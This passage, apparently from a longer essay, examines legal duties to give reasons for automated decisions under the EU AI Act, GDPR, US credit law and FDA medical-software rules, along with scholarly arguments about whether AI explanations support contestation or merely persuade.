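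Article 86 was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but its start date is now less clear. The EU has since amended the Act, and Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the main deadline for Annex III systems moved to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main duties for high-risk systems, so delaying those duties doesn't automatically delay the right. But the right depends on a system counting as high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the same chapter as those duties. Someone relying on Article 86 in December 2026 could therefore expect a dispute over whether it applied yet. The GDPR rights are already in force and don't depend on the new deadline.

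### Reasons from public bodies and lenders

Public bodies had to give reasons for many of their decisions long before they used AI. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires EU institutions to give reasons. English law imposes no general duty to do so, but statutes and courts impose one in many situations. These reasons usually state the relevant rule, the facts, and why the facts do or don't satisfy the rule. They are closer to a justification than to an account of the official's thought process.

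Vredenburgh cites two purposes that reasons serve in English law. They help people predict what a body will decide in future, and they help someone with a right of appeal know whether she has grounds to use it. In a 2004 planning case, *South Buckinghamshire v Porter*, the House of Lords required reasons to be intelligible and adequate, but said they were addressed to parties who knew the issues well. That standard may be fair to a developer with a lawyer, but a benefits claimant who receives a letter about a computer-generated debt may not know what the issues are.

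In the US, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a lender that refuses an application to give the principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she failed to reach the required score. But the official commentary on Regulation B doesn't require the lender to describe how or why a factor counted against her, so a notice can say "length of residence" without saying that she had lived at her address for too short a time.

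If a lender refuses a woman a loan and gives her a three-word explanation that mentions her address, anyone can read it, but it doesn't tell her why the lender thinks her address matters. The explanation may help her find a mistake, and it gives her some idea of what to change, but it doesn't justify the refusal. By Vredenburgh's standard, the lender would also have to state its rule and its main reasons for that rule.

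The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued guidance in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to lenders that use AI. The bureau said that lenders must give specific and accurate reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. In May 2025 it withdrew 67 guidance documents on many subjects as part of a general retreat from such guidance. An applicant's right to reasons comes from the Act and Regulation B, so it doesn't depend on any of these documents.

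### Software for doctors and software for patients

Under US law, how medical software is regulated depends on the reader's expertise. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions.

1. It doesn't analyse medical images or signals from certain devices.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or published guidelines.
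3. It supports a health professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis of its recommendations, so that she doesn't have to rely primarily on them.

The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can see the basis of a recommendation can notice when it is wrong. The Food and Drug Administration recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data they used and how they tested it. The description of how it reaches its recommendations is an explanation, while the test results are part of a justification. The doctor also needs to know which patient details the software used and which were missing.

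The FDA relaxed parts of its guidance in January 2026. For example, it said it did not intend to enforce device rules against some software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is medically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It did not extend this exemption to software that advises patients or their carers. A system could therefore qualify when it recommends a statin to a patient's doctor, but not when it gives the patient the same recommendation with the same supporting evidence.

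This supports the critics' claim that the value of an explanation depends on who receives it. For the patient, the law relies more on outside review than on her ability to judge the advice. But the FDA hasn't necessarily checked every health app she might use. Software for general wellness falls outside the device rules, the agency chooses not to enforce them for some low-risk products, and a company can dispute whether its general-purpose chatbot is a medical product. The assumption about doctors is optimistic too, since in experiments explanations have sometimes persuaded doctors to accept wrong advice.

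### Reasons that mainly persuade

Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach (2023), in *The Case Against Explainability*, ask whether explanations from AI systems can do what reasons do in law. They identify four functions of giving reasons and assess whether explanations for lay users serve each one.

- *Better decisions*: someone who has to write down reasons may think more slowly and carefully. An algorithm doesn't become more careful because software will later explain its output.
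- *Due process*: reasons help people prepare an appeal. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that current methods give only clues about what a model did, which lay people can't interpret and can't safely rely on.
- *Human agency*: reasons show respect for the person affected and let the decision-maker act as a responsible person. A machine has no agency of its own to express, and it is doubtful whether it can show respect for someone else's.
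- *Authority*: reasons make people more willing to accept a decision. Explanations from AI systems can do this very well, even when the decision is wrong.

The fourth function is dangerous when the other three fail, because people may accept decisions that have not become more careful or easier to challenge. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues also point out that the two sides often want different things from an explanation. A loan applicant wants one that helps her get the decision changed, while the lender may prefer one that makes her give up. They cite a 2017 survey of several hundred papers, which found that research on using explanations to increase trust and persuade users had grown sharply, while research on transparency had levelled off or declined.

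This is a legal argument rather than an experiment, and it is least convincing on the first function. Knowing that they will have to defend their criteria can push a bank's managers to choose better ones, even though it has no effect on the model itself. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues acknowledge a possible effect on the people who design and use a system, but expect it to be small. Its size probably depends on whether anyone outside the bank reads the reasons and can act on them. The argument also applies to justifications written by software, which can be at least as persuasive as explanations and can defend almost any decision.

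### Making reasons useful for contesting decisions

Defenders of justification can reply that reasons do more than persuade if institutions also check decisions. A stated reason, such as a limit on debts, gives an applicant something to dispute, but this helps her only if someone who can change the decision considers her reply. Vredenburgh makes the same point about explanations, which people can't use to overturn a refusal of benefits without an appeals process. That process doesn't help people who don't know whether they have grounds to appeal.

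Metikoš and van Domselaar (2025), in *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI*, also draw on the values of contestation to specify what the explanation rights in the GDPR and the AI Act require for AI used in courts. On this approach, an explanation is judged by what it lets a person challenge. A claimant who wants to correct her recorded income needs different information from one who objects to the use of income at all.

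Schmude, Yurrita and colleagues (2025), in *Two Means to an End Goal*, asked 14 experts on AI regulation how this might work for a French system that predicts welfare fraud. The system covers 13 million households and flags about 100,000 a year for detailed investigation. The experts distinguished court challenges from other routes, such as a complaint to the agency, and individual challenges from collective ones. A claimant can use her payslips to show that her own file is wrong. But she would need data on many households to show that the system singles out disadvantaged people, and a campaign group or regulator is more likely to obtain it. The experts also warned that neither explanations nor a right to contest will help much if the policy behind the system is flawed, since an accurate system could still enforce an unjust rule.

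Collective checks can combine Taylor's focus on outcomes with a demand for reasons. Under a US rule of thumb from the 1970s, regulators treated a hiring procedure as suspect if it selected one group at less than 80% of the rate of the most successful group. Suppose an employer's software accepts 60 of 200 male applicants (30%) and 20 of 100 female applicants (20%). The women's rate is two-thirds of the men's. This gap doesn't prove discrimination, but it gives a regulator grounds to ask the employer to justify the procedure, without any applicant having to detect the pattern from her own rejection letter.

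An institution also can't rely on complaints to find its mistakes, because many people who receive a wrong decision will accept it. Suppose a lender refuses 10,000 applications and receives 100 complaints. Experienced staff reassess a random sample of 200 refusals and find that 30, or 15%, were wrong. This suggests that between 1,000 and 2,000 of all the refusals were wrong. If the lender accurately recorded the reasons for each refusal, it may find that most of the 30 mistakes came from one rule. It can then reopen every application the rule affected, including those of people who never complained.
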